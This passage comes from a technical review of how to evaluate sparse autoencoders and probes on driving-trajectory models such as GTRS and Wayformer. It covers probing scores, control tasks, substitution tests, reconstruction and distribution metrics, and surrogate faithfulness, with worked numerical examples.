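For an SAE, it also matters whether a property belongs to a single unit or is scattered over many. Motzkus and Bernhard designed two scores for this. Both concern the ego status, meaning the velocity, acceleration and driving command (left, straight or right) that their planners receive as inputs. The ego correlation score is

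$$S_{\text{corr}} = \frac{\max_i |r_{i1}| + \dots + \max_i |r_{iJ}|}{J}$$

where $J$ is the number of ego variables and $r_{ij}$ is the Pearson correlation between unit $i$ and variable $j$. The Pearson correlation is 1 or −1 if the two lie on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The score takes the best unit for each variable and averages the results. With best correlations of 0.95 for velocity, 0.70 for acceleration and 0.80 for the command, it would be 0.82.

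The score can understate how well a unit tracks the command. Suppose the experimenter codes left, straight and right as −1, 0 and 1, and 10% of scenes are left turns and 10% are right turns. A unit that is active in every left turn and nowhere else would have an absolute correlation of only 0.75 with the command.

The ego probing score lets probes combine all units:

$$S_{\text{probe}} = 0.5\, F_{\text{cmd}} + 0.5\, R^2_{\text{ego}} - 0.2 \max(0,\; a_{\text{sc}} - a_{\text{random}})$$

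$R^2_{\text{ego}}$ measures how well a linear regression predicts velocity and acceleration. $F_{\text{cmd}}$ is the macro-F1 of a classifier for the driving command. The F1 of a class is high only if the classifier identifies most scenes in that class and assigns few other scenes to it, and macro-F1 gives each class equal weight. In a dataset with 80% straight driving, a classifier that always predicts "straight" has an accuracy of 0.80 but a macro-F1 of 0.30.

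The last term penalises an SAE for having units that identify individual driving logs. A log is one continuous recording, and its neighbouring frames look almost alike, so an SAE may learn units that identify particular recordings rather than general features of driving. To detect this, Motzkus and Bernhard train another classifier to predict the log from the SAE units. Its accuracy is $a_{\text{sc}}$, and $a_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing.

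Suppose there are 100 logs, so guessing gives 0.01. SAE A has a macro-F1 of 0.90 and an $R^2$ of 0.84, but the log classifier reaches 0.40:

$$S_{\text{probe}} = 0.45 + 0.42 - 0.2 \times 0.39 = 0.792$$

SAE B has a macro-F1 of 0.86, an $R^2$ of 0.78 and a log accuracy of 0.03. Its score is 0.43 + 0.39 − 0.004 = 0.816, so it scores higher than SAE A although its ego probes are worse. The chosen weight of 0.2 makes the penalty mild. An SAE with perfect ego probes would still score about 0.80 even if every log could be identified from its features.

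### What the scores show for GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard computed both scores for twelve SAEs trained on GTRS:

| SAE type | Units | Active at once | Ego correlation | Ego probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 0.710 | 0.823 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 0.757 | 0.845 |
| TopK | 256 | 64 | 0.845 | 0.910 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 0.801 | 0.893 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 0.760 | 0.903 |
| Matryoshka | 64 | 16 | 0.475 | 0.760 |
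| Matryoshka | 128 | 32 | 0.560 | 0.841 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 0.615 | 0.882 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 64 | 0.721 | 0.898 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 0.785 | 0.911 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 0.532 | 0.444 |
| Matryoshka and archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 0.536 | 0.640 |

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested subsets of its units, so that the first few units reconstruct the activations roughly and the rest add detail. An archetypal SAE builds each dictionary direction as a weighted average of real activations.

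Among the TopK SAEs, ego correlation peaks at 256 units and then falls. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to larger dictionaries spreading the ego variables over more units. For example, if speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 50 km/h, a small dictionary might have one unit whose value rises linearly with speed, with a correlation of 1. A large one might have ten units, each with the value 1 in its own 5 km/h band and 0 elsewhere. The units for the slowest and fastest bands would correlate with speed at 0.52 in absolute value, and those for the middle bands at only 0.06. But a probe that multiplies each unit by the midpoint of its band and sums the results would predict speed to within 2.5 km/h, with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

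The two TopK SAEs with 1,024 units fit this account. When up to 128 units can be active instead of 64, the best single units become less informative (0.801 to 0.760), while the probing score rises slightly (0.893 to 0.903). Matryoshka SAEs don't fit it, because their ego correlation keeps rising with size. Large dictionaries can therefore spread a property across units, but the training method also matters.

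The archetypal SAE scored 0.46 lower on probing than the TopK SAE of the same size, and Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that it memorises recordings. The penalty alone can't account for this gap, because it subtracts at most 0.2. Memorisation could also lower the score because the ego probes are tested on logs that they didn't see in training, where units for particular recordings are of little help.

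The smallest Matryoshka SAE reproduces only about 1% of the variation in the activations, yet its probing score is 0.760. The three ego variables account for little of the variation, so an SAE can preserve them and score well while losing nearly everything else about the scene. The table has no row for probes on GTRS's original activations, so it doesn't show how much ego information each SAE lost.

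### Route intent in clusters of units

Gagvani and colleagues report that clusters of SAE units recover their planner's route intent with 98.3% accuracy. They used no probe. Their procedure was:

1. Take the SAE for the planner's last transformer block and drop the units that are active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes. This leaves 258 of 384 units.
2. Link two units if their on-off patterns across scenes have a correlation of at least 0.35. Linked units form four clusters, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 units.
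3. Assign each scene to the cluster with the highest average activation.
4. Give each cluster the most common route instruction among its scenes, and count how often this matches the scene's actual instruction.

Labels are used only in the last step. Two of the four clusters corresponded to driving straight, one at low speed and one at high speed, and the other two corresponded to left and right turns.

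The clusters were 99.8% accurate on straight scenes, 92.9% on left turns and 86.4% on right turns. For the overall accuracy to be 98.3%, between 78% and 89% of scenes must go straight, so always answering "straight" would be right equally often. The clusters make at least 85% fewer errors than this baseline. Their average accuracy across the three classes, weighted equally, is only 93.0%, and they miss about one right turn in seven.

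A more serious problem is that the planner receives the route instruction as an input. The initial query contains the instruction, encoded as a one-hot vector with three possible values, and the vehicle's past motion. The SAE is applied to the same query four blocks later. Reading the instruction directly from the input would give 100% accuracy. The speed difference between the straight clusters has a similar explanation, since the past motion includes velocity.

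The result shows that the instruction is prominent enough in the planner's activations to group the units without labels. A network could instead encode the instruction in a faint direction that only a trained probe would find. However, the result does not show that the planner detects an upcoming left turn from the camera image.

The grouping also depends on the threshold. At a correlation of 0.20, nearly all the units merge into one cluster, and the procedure can only give the same answer for every scene. At 0.40, the four main clusters remain, and a clustering method without a threshold puts 94.3% of the units in the same groups, so the structure isn't an artifact of choosing 0.35.

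The large number of frames makes the result look more precise than it is. Gagvani and colleagues used 106,360 validation frames from Waymo's dataset (*WOD-E2E*, 2025), which has 4,021 segments totaling about 12 hours. Based on the frame counts, I estimate that the validation frames come from at most about 800 segments of roughly 11 seconds each. If the instruction stays the same throughout a segment, the standard error of the accuracy is closer to 0.5 percentage points than to the 0.04 one would get by treating the frames as independent.

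### Perfectly readable and never used

Even a perfect probe on a property that isn't an input can mislead. Suppose a predictor's activations consist of two numbers, $h = (v, n)$, where $v$ is a car's speed in metres per second and $n$ is the number of its neighbours. The decoder computes how far the car will travel in five seconds:

$$\text{distance} = 5 \times h_1 + 0 \times h_2$$

For a car at 8 m/s with three neighbours, $h$ is (8, 3) and the predicted distance is 40 m. A probe that returns $h_2$ gives the correct number of neighbours in every scene. But the predicted distance is 40 m whether $h_2$ is 0, 3 or 20. An engineer who concluded from the probe's success that the model uses surrounding traffic to make its prediction would be wrong.

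Real networks can behave this way because training often doesn't penalize them for keeping information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks trained on sentences can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. A driving model also has several outputs, so a property that doesn't affect the shape of a path may still affect the probability the model assigns to that path.

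A probe can also read a property from activations that the decoder ignores. Suppose that in all the recorded scenes, a car with $n$ neighbours drives at speed $v = 14 - 2n$. The probe $14 - 2h_2$ then reads speed perfectly, although it uses only $h_2$, the number that the decoder ignores. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls such a direction "dead weight", meaning that it has a large weight in the probe but practically no effect on the output.

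The mistake appears when someone uses the probe's direction to change the activations. To raise the probe's speed estimate from 8 to 10 m/s, they would lower $h_2$ from 3 to 2. The predicted distance should then rise to 50 m, but it stays at 40 m. *Pretty Linear Liars* measures this failure by the average squared difference between the actual output and the output the change should have produced, here $10^2 = 100$. A small penalty on large weights helps only partly. The resulting probe, $0.8h_1 - 0.4h_2 + 2.8$, is still perfect on the recorded scenes and still puts some weight on $h_2$, which the model doesn't use.

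*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) looked for this mismatch in SAE units of language models. It ranked the units twice, by their alignment with a probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" was to them. Many units that aligned closely with the probe's weights had little influence on the choice.

### Controls for probes

Apart from the question of use, a probe's accuracy may say more about the probe or the data than about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this for probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in the activations of the language model ELMo. They gave every distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising what goes with each.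 The difference between the real and the control accuracy is called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was about as accurate on the real labels (97.3%), but it reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

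In driving data, random labels can be assigned by log instead of by word. The experimenter draws one random speed class for each log, applies it to all of the log's frames, and splits the frames randomly into training and test sets. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, it may only be recognising logs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels within each group, a second control that would also work here with logs as the groups. The shuffle would hurt the performance of a probe that reads the car's current speed, but not of one that only recognises the log.

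Selectivity is more useful as a warning than as a way to rank probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that giving each word a fixed random label makes the task unnatural, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. Similarly, a car speeds up and brakes during a log while its random label stays the same. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control task made one probing method look the least selective, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive because the probe may have used either the property or something spurious.

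Holding out whole logs is a stricter remedy for log recognition. With a random split of the frames, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore test their ego probes on logs that contributed no training frames. Assigning random labels to each log is pointless with this split, because no probe could predict the random label of an unseen log better than chance. Held-out logs may still not be fully independent of the training logs, since the planners' data include recordings of the same place on different dates. Holding out places as well would remove this overlap.

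The remaining control is to freeze a network with the same architecture and random weights, then fully train a probe on it. This control is especially important for trajectory prediction because many interesting properties are inputs or simple functions of them. A random layer with 128 outputs can preserve a handful of input numbers well enough for a linear probe to recover them. Taş and Wagner plot probe accuracy over the course of training, but the start of these curves cannot replace this control because the probes are also untrained at that point.

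Suppose an engineer probes a predictor for "pedestrian on the crosswalk" and gets these invented results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network, random split of frames | 0.95 |
| Same, with one random label per log | 0.96 |
| Trained network, held-out logs | 0.90 |
| Untrained network, held-out logs | 0.88 |
| Always "no pedestrian", held-out logs | 0.85 |

The probe's score of 0.95 is weak evidence that the network represents the concept, because the probe could reach it by recognising which log each example came from. On new logs, the probe beats always guessing the most common answer by five points. A probe on a network with random weights beats it by three, so training accounts for the other two.

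## Whether the concepts reproduce the model's predictions

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. To find out whether a set of concepts contains what the model does use, an experimenter can replace the activations with their reconstruction from the concepts, let the rest of the network run, and compare the new prediction with the old one. For an SAE in a trajectory predictor, this substitution test has four steps:

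1. Run the predictor on a scene that the SAE did not see in training. Store the activations $h$ at the SAE's position, along with the predicted paths and their probabilities.
2. Encode $h$ into unit values and decode these into the reconstruction $\hat{h}$.
3. Run the same scene again, but overwrite $h$ with $\hat{h}$ before the later layers continue.
4. Compare the two predictions, and repeat this for many scenes.

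*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which studies language models, treats the network that runs on the SAE reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as a proxy for the original. The layers after the SAE are the same in both runs, so any difference between the predictions comes from the reconstruction.

If the predictions agree, the unit values contain the information the later layers needed for these scenes. Agreement is only impressive if few units are active, because a dictionary with one unit for each activation could copy $h$ exactly and pass the test without explaining anything.

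### How close the reconstruction is to the activations

Many evaluations stop after step 2 and compare $\hat{h}$ with $h$, which is cheaper because the later layers don't have to run. The mean squared error averages the squared difference over $N$ scenes and $d$ activations:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N d} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \lVert h_s - \hat{h}_s \rVert_2^2$$

The mean squared error (MSE) of a reconstruction depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger, the MSE would be a hundred times larger for an equally good reconstruction. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that MSE therefore varies a lot across layers and model sizes.

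Motzkus and Bernhard use two metrics without this problem, cosine similarity and explained variance:

$$\cos(h, \hat{h}) = \frac{h^\top \hat{h}}{\lVert h \rVert_2 \lVert \hat{h} \rVert_2}, \qquad \text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(h - \hat{h})}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

Cosine similarity and explained variance are both 1 for a perfect reconstruction, but an imperfect one can also reach 1. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so it is 1 if $\hat{h}$ points in the same direction as $h$ but is half as long. Explained variance isn't affected by constant errors, so it is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect except that it adds the same vector to the activations in every scene.

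A more serious problem is that these metrics give the most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most, but the later layers may rely on other directions. Suppose the activations are two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero. The first has variance 100 and reflects how crowded the scene is, but the decoder does not use it. The second has variance 1, and the decoder multiplies it by 5 to predict how many metres the car will move to the left.

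An SAE that keeps the first number and drops the second explains 99% of the variance. For activations of (10, 1), the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction is 0.995. But the predicted movement to the left falls from 5 m to 0 m, and sideways movement also disappears in all the other scenes, so the model no longer predicts any turns. An SAE that keeps only the second number explains 1% of the variance and leaves every prediction unchanged.

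Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured something similar in language models. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a few extremely large activations cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. Their SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the dominant direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

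$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}$$

In the two-number example, $w$ is 100/101 and the ratio is 101. The SAE misses about 1% of the variance overall but 100% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

It isn't clear whether trajectory predictors have such a direction, since the large activations in language models are tied to how those models process text. A simple check is to find the direction with the most variance, remove it from both $h$ and $\hat{h}$, and compute the explained variance again. If the direction dominates, Delisle and Tan suggest training the SAE on activations without it and adding it back afterwards. In the models they tested, this reduced the error outside the direction by up to 33.9%.

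Even a small error in the reconstructed activations can matter if later layers amplify it. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) make this argument for image classifiers in *FACE*. If a layer multiplies an activation by 200, an error of 0.01 changes the result by 2, which can be enough to change the predicted class. They took images that a network classified with 100% accuracy and replaced the activations with reconstructions from CRAFT, a concept method that minimises only the reconstruction error. Accuracy fell to 40% for the class "train". Their own method also penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, and it kept accuracy at 100% for every class.

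Conversely, SAEs trained to preserve a language model's output typically have a large reconstruction error but change the output little, as *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes. Reconstruction metrics are still useful for finding bad SAEs early, but they can't replace steps 3 and 4.

### The Wayformer SAE

Motzkus and colleagues ran the substitution test on a version of Wayformer with half the usual number of layers and half the hidden size. The SAE rebuilds the flattened scene embedding, which has 12,288 numbers, from at most 128 of its 49,152 units. Of those 49,152 units, 26,999 were active at least once.

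The paper describes the SAE's MSE of 0.006 as very low, but this is hard to judge without the variance of the activations. If the average variance per activation were 1, the SAE would explain about 99.4% of it, but if it were 0.01, the SAE would explain only 40%.

The change in the predictions is easier to interpret. With the SAE in place, the closest predicted path was an average of 0.263 m from the unmodified model's top-1 trajectory (minADE). This is about a fifth of the model's usual minADE of 1.35 m, measured against the path the car actually took.

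The 0.263 m change is small relative to the model's own error of 1.35 m, but that doesn't show that the SAE is faithful. An unmodified Wayformer would score exactly 0 m against its own top-1 trajectory, however bad its forecasts were. The same 0.263 m would also look better with a less accurate model, because the model's normal error would be larger.

The average could also hide rare but large failures. A shift of about 26 cm in every scene gives the same mean as a shift of 2.6 m in one scene out of ten and none in the others. In the second case, an engineer would want to know which scenes are affected, so the test should report the worst few percent of scenes as well as the mean.

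### When the paths stay the same and the probabilities change

The most important limitation of the Wayformer result is that minADE does not depend on the probability of the closest path. Suppose the unmodified model gives "straight" a probability of 0.7 and "left" 0.3, and the substitution swaps these probabilities but leaves both paths unchanged. The minADE to the old top-1 trajectory is zero because that trajectory is still among the predicted paths, but a planner that relies on the most likely path would now plan for the car to turn left.

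The simplest measure that detects this is top-1 agreement, the share of scenes in which the same mode has the highest probability before and after the substitution. In Wayformer, each mode comes from a fixed query vector, so the experimenter can match modes by their query. The path for a query may also change, so it helps to report the average distance between the old and new top-1 trajectories. For the two paths in the earlier minADE example, "straight" through (5, 0), (10, 1) and (15, 2) and "left" through (5, 0), (9, 3) and (10, 8), this distance is 3.35 m.

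Top-1 agreement doesn't register a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 if the same mode stays on top. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does, because it compares all the probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \hat{\pi}) = \sum_m \pi_m \ln \frac{\pi_m}{\hat{\pi}_m}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. For a swap of the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it is $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 \ln(0.3/0.7) \approx 0.34$. By Pinsker's inequality, which Bhusal and colleagues use to justify their method, the absolute changes in probability add up to at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$. For the swap, this limit is 0.82 and the actual sum is 0.8.

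This version compares only the probabilities, so it misses changes in the paths. For Wayformer, the experimenter can compare the full distributions, because the mixture formula assigns a density to every possible path. The experimenter draws many paths from the original distribution, computes the logarithm of each path's density under the original and the modified distribution, and averages the differences. The result depends heavily on the predicted spread. If a mode's position shifts by 0.3 m in one direction at one time step, this adds 4.5 to that mode's divergence when the standard deviation is 0.1 m, but only 0.045 when it is 1 m. A shift of a few centimetres in the first half second can therefore add more to the divergence than a shift of a metre at the end.

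Some predictors also output a fixed set of paths without any spread. The earth mover's distance works for these too, and its result is in metres. It treats the probabilities as piles of earth lying on the paths, and measures the least work needed to turn the old piles into the new ones:

$$W = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{m,n} \gamma_{mn} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mu_{m,t} - \hat{\mu}_{n,t} \rVert_2$$

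Here $\gamma_{mn}$ is the probability moved from old path $m$ to new path $n$. The amounts leaving each old path must add up to its old probability, and the amounts arriving at each new path must add up to its new probability. In the swap, a probability of 0.4 moves by 3.35 m, so $W$ is 1.34 m.

The table compares the measures on three invented reconstructions. The original prediction is always "straight" with 0.7 and "left" with 0.3.

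| What the reconstruction does | minADE to old top-1 | Same top-1 mode? | KL divergence of the probabilities | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two probabilities | 0 m | No | 0.34 | 1.34 m |
| Shifts both paths sideways by 0.3 m | 0.30 m | Yes | 0 | 0.30 m |
| Replaces the left-turn path with a second copy of the straight one | 0 m | Yes | 0 | 1.00 m |

The last case is probably the most dangerous because the model no longer predicts that the car may turn left. Only the earth mover's distance shows this loss. The harmless sideways shift has the worst minADE of the three.

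It makes sense to report several metrics, since no single one is enough. For an image model, *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports normalised MSE, cosine similarity, KL divergence and the drop in accuracy. The experimenter should also compute the metrics separately for the situations that matter most. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new way of training SAEs for the language model GPT-2 with the standard one. On ordinary text, the new SAEs changed the output slightly less, with a KL divergence 1% to 3% lower. But on one language task, the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with them than with the standard SAEs. Similarly, an SAE for a trajectory prediction model could preserve the predictions for thousands of cars driving straight but fail for cars that yield to pedestrians.

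### Reconstruction and driving scores for GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard ran a substitution test on the planner GTRS, but compared driving quality instead of predictions. They inserted each of their twelve SAEs into the planner and computed the EPDMS of the trajectories it selected. The table lists the SAEs in order of explained variance.

| SAE type | Units | Active at once | Cosine similarity | Explained variance | EPDMS |
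|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 64 | 16 | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.080 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 0.939 | 0.873 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka and archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.238 |
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.418 |
| Matryoshka | 128 | 32 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.494 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.510 |
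| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.508 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.552 |
| TopK | 256 | 64 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.497 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.524 |
| No SAE (unmodified planner) | | | | | 0.524 |

Explained variance is a reasonable guide to the driving score overall, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but it is much less reliable for individual SAEs. The eight SAEs with an explained variance above 0.98 have scores from 0.418 to 0.552. The planner drives better with the 64-unit TopK SAE than with the 128-unit one, although the 64-unit SAE reconstructs the activations worse. With the archetypal SAE, the planner loses more than two thirds of its score even though the explained variance is 0.873.

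One possible reason is that most of the variance doesn't matter for the choice between candidates. GTRS has one activation vector per candidate trajectory, and all candidates in a scene share the same road, traffic and weather. Suppose 98% of the variance is between scenes and 2% is between the candidates within a scene. An SAE that gave every candidate the average vector for its scene would explain 98% of the variance, but the planner would give all the candidates in a scene the same score. To test this, one could subtract the scene average from each vector before computing the explained variance.

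With the 1,024-unit TopK SAE that has 128 active units, the planner scores 0.552, compared with 0.524 without an SAE. This improvement counts against the SAE's faithfulness, because the score would be unchanged if the planner had selected the same trajectory in every scene, so the SAE must have changed some of its decisions. An explanation of a model should also reproduce its mistakes, since these are often what an engineer wants to understand.

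A score of exactly 0.524 doesn't prove faithfulness either. If the unmodified planner scores 0.9 in one scene and 0.1 in another, and adding the SAE swaps those scores, the average is still 0.5 even though the planner behaves differently in both scenes. The Matryoshka SAE that matches the original score may have preserved nearly all the planner's decisions, or it may have made some better and others worse.

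SAEs can also improve the predictions of language models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that inserting an SAE into some early layers of a text model lowered the model's loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a method whose reconstructions make the correct next word more likely than the original activations do. Its reconstruction error was higher than a TopK SAE's (0.24 against 0.13), and its KL divergence from the original model was more than four times as large. *ScopeSAE* attributes both differences to the removal of parts of the activations that don't help to predict the next word, rather than to bad reconstruction. This defence is fair if the goal is better predictions, but an explanation of the original model should also cover the removed parts, so for that purpose the larger divergence is a flaw.

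For the same reason, the higher score that Motzkus and Bernhard obtained by ablating three units is evidence about correcting the planner, not about the SAE's faithfulness.

Agreement would be easy to measure for GTRS. The SAE can't alter the candidates, so the experimenter can count how often the planner selects the same one with and without the SAE. Because two candidates may be nearly identical, it also helps to check how the unmodified planner scored the new choice. If it gave the old choice 0.91 and the new one 0.90, the change hardly matters, but if it gave the new one 0.40, the SAE has lost something important.

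### The surrogate argument of Kumar and Ahuja

Suppose an SAE passes all these tests. An engineer who reads that "car ahead" has a value of 2.1 and "left turn" a value of 0.8 still can't work out what the model will predict, because the rest of the network does that calculation. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that a test of faithfulness has to include this step explicitly. They call the function that turns an explanation into an output a surrogate. If $\phi(x)$ is the model's output, $E(x)$ the explanation, $s$ the surrogate and $d$ a measure of difference, then

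$$\text{Faith}(E) = \int d\big(\phi(x),\, s(E(x))\big)\, dx$$

In practice, the integral becomes an average over test inputs, and lower values are better. The substitution test fits this definition, with the SAE's decoder and the rest of the network as the surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja object that such a surrogate is too complex. It should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a person has to do in their head. It should also use every part of the explanation, including any importance scores for the concepts, and the comparison should cover all of the model's outputs.

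Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum. For output $i$, with concept values $c_{i,k}$ and importances $\alpha_{i,k}$, the surrogate predicts

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

If "pedestrian" has a value of 1.5 and an importance of 2, and "car ahead" has a value of 0.4 and an importance of 1, the predicted score for "wait" is 1.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. If the model's actual score is 3.6, the error is 0.2. SURF averages these errors over all outputs. It also converts the predicted and actual scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between them. This second measure is an earth mover's distance in which all outputs are equally far apart, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It would be 0.4 for the swapped probabilities.

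Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used the weights of an image classifier's final layer as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. They compared SURF with the test used for ICE, an earlier concept method. That test reconstructs the activations and runs the original final layer on them.

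| Explanation | Probability error, ICE's test | Probability error, SURF | Top-1 agreement, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Correct concepts, random importances | 0.000 | 0.862 | 97.5% |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.882 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

ICE's test can't detect the random importances because it never uses them. The same is true of any substitution test, which checks the unit values but not claims about which units matter most. The middle row also shows that a surrogate can agree with the model on the most likely class in 97.5% of cases and still get most of the probabilities badly wrong.

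Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven concept methods on image models, with five concepts per output. In object classification with ResNet-50, an SAE came closest to the model. It agreed with the model on the top class for 99.2% of images, but its probability error was 0.195. ICE agreed almost as often (98.9%), with an error of 0.628. In a task with a continuous output, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the SAE's surrogate differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

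That verdict depends on how much error one accepts, and they set no threshold. The age model was wrong by 5.14 years on average, so some users might tolerate an error of 3.67 years. Their SAEs could also use only five active units, compared with 128 for the Wayformer SAE, and allowing more might have reduced the error. But as they added concepts, the SAE's score improved only at first and then fluctuated.

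Kumar and Ahuja's criticism of the substitution test is strongest when people are supposed to reason with the concepts. An engineer who edits a unit inside a running planner doesn't need a simple surrogate, because the planner computes the result. A good substitution result is the more relevant evidence for that purpose. They accept that KL divergence is suitable for comparing SAEs but argue that it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough.

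### What a surrogate for trajectories would need

SURF applies only to a model's final linear layer, and Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. Planners that score candidates come closest to having such a layer. If the SAE is placed directly before the scoring step, each candidate has its own unit values $z_i$, and a surrogate could predict its score as a constant plus $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i$. The experimenter would then check whether the surrogate selects the same candidate as the planner. If the scoring head has several layers, the weighted sum is only an approximation, so part of the error comes from the surrogate rather than the concepts.

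Wayformer is harder because its SAE is on the scene embedding, with the whole decoder still to come. A direct extension would let each unit move every point of every path and change every probability:

$$\hat{\mu}_{m,t} = \bar{\mu}_{m,t} + \sum_i z_i\, a_{i,m,t}, \qquad \hat{\pi}_m = \text{softmax}_m\Big(b_m + \sum_i z_i\, w_{i,m}\Big)$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_{m,t}$ is the average position for mode $m$ at time $t$, $a_{i,m,t}$ is the displacement caused by unit $i$, and $b_m$ and $w_{i,m}$ determine the probabilities. With 6 modes and 16 time steps, each unit has 192 displacement numbers and 6 probability weights. A scene with 128 active units therefore has 25,344 numbers, too many for a person to add up mentally.

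The modes also lack fixed meanings. In an image classifier, output 17 may always be "rabbit", but the third mode of a predictor may be a left turn in one scene and a lane change in another, so a fixed weight between "turning lane" and the third mode would mean little. One solution is to group the predicted paths by manoeuvre, such as left, right, straight and stop, and train the surrogate to predict each group's probability and average endpoint. This is much simpler, but the surrogate no longer predicts when the car brakes or how wide it turns. The earth mover's distance can compare the predicted paths with the surrogate's paths without matching modes by number, and it counts a path that is off by 20 cm as a small error.

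A weighted sum also can't express that one concept matters only in the presence of another. Suppose a pedestrian on the left crosswalk shortens a car's predicted path by 20 m if the car is turning left, and has no effect otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum gives these results:

| Car turning left | Pedestrian on the left crosswalk | Model shortens the path by | Surrogate shortens the path by |
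|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 m | −5 m |
| Yes | No | 0 m | 5 m |
| No | Yes | 0 m | 5 m |
| Yes | Yes | 20 m | 15 m |

The surrogate is off by 5 m every time, although both concepts are correct and the model uses no others. A separate surrogate for each manoeuvre would remove the error here, because the pedestrian concept would have one weight for left turns and another for driving straight. Each added surrogate makes the explanation longer, so an evaluation should report the number of weights alongside the error.

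Kumar and Ahuja's randomisation test applies here with little change. The experimenter gives each unit the weights of another unit and measures the error again. If the error barely rises, most of the fit comes from the average paths and little from the concepts.

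## Whether a concept responds to the cue it is named after

Reproducing the predictions doesn't depend on what the concepts are named, so the names need a separate test. In the Wayformer SAE of Motzkus and colleagues, the top scenes for some units shared no distinct property. Unit 23899 was active in only one recorded scenario, so it could have been named after anything in that scenario.

### Predicting when a unit will be active

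A name becomes testable once it predicts something about scenes that nobody used to choose it:

1. Write the name down as a rule that doesn't mention the unit. "Car ahead" could mean another vehicle in the same lane, at most 30 m in front.
2. Apply the rule to scenes that played no part in training the SAE or naming the unit.
3. Run the model on these scenes and record where the unit is active.
4. Count the missed activations (the cue is there but the unit is inactive) and the false ones (the unit is active without the cue).

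This is cheap for a predictor like Wayformer, because positions and lanes are part of its input and a program can apply the rule. Suppose 1,000 new scenes give these invented counts:

| | Car ahead | No car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 180 | 60 |
| Unit inactive | 220 | 540 |

When the unit is active, there is a car ahead 75% of the time. A unit that was active at random would reach 40%, the share of all scenes with a car ahead, so the name "car ahead" has some value. But the unit misses 55% of the cars ahead. If 54 of the 60 false activations occur at traffic lights, and 200 of the 220 misses occur on roads without them, "traffic light" is probably the better name.

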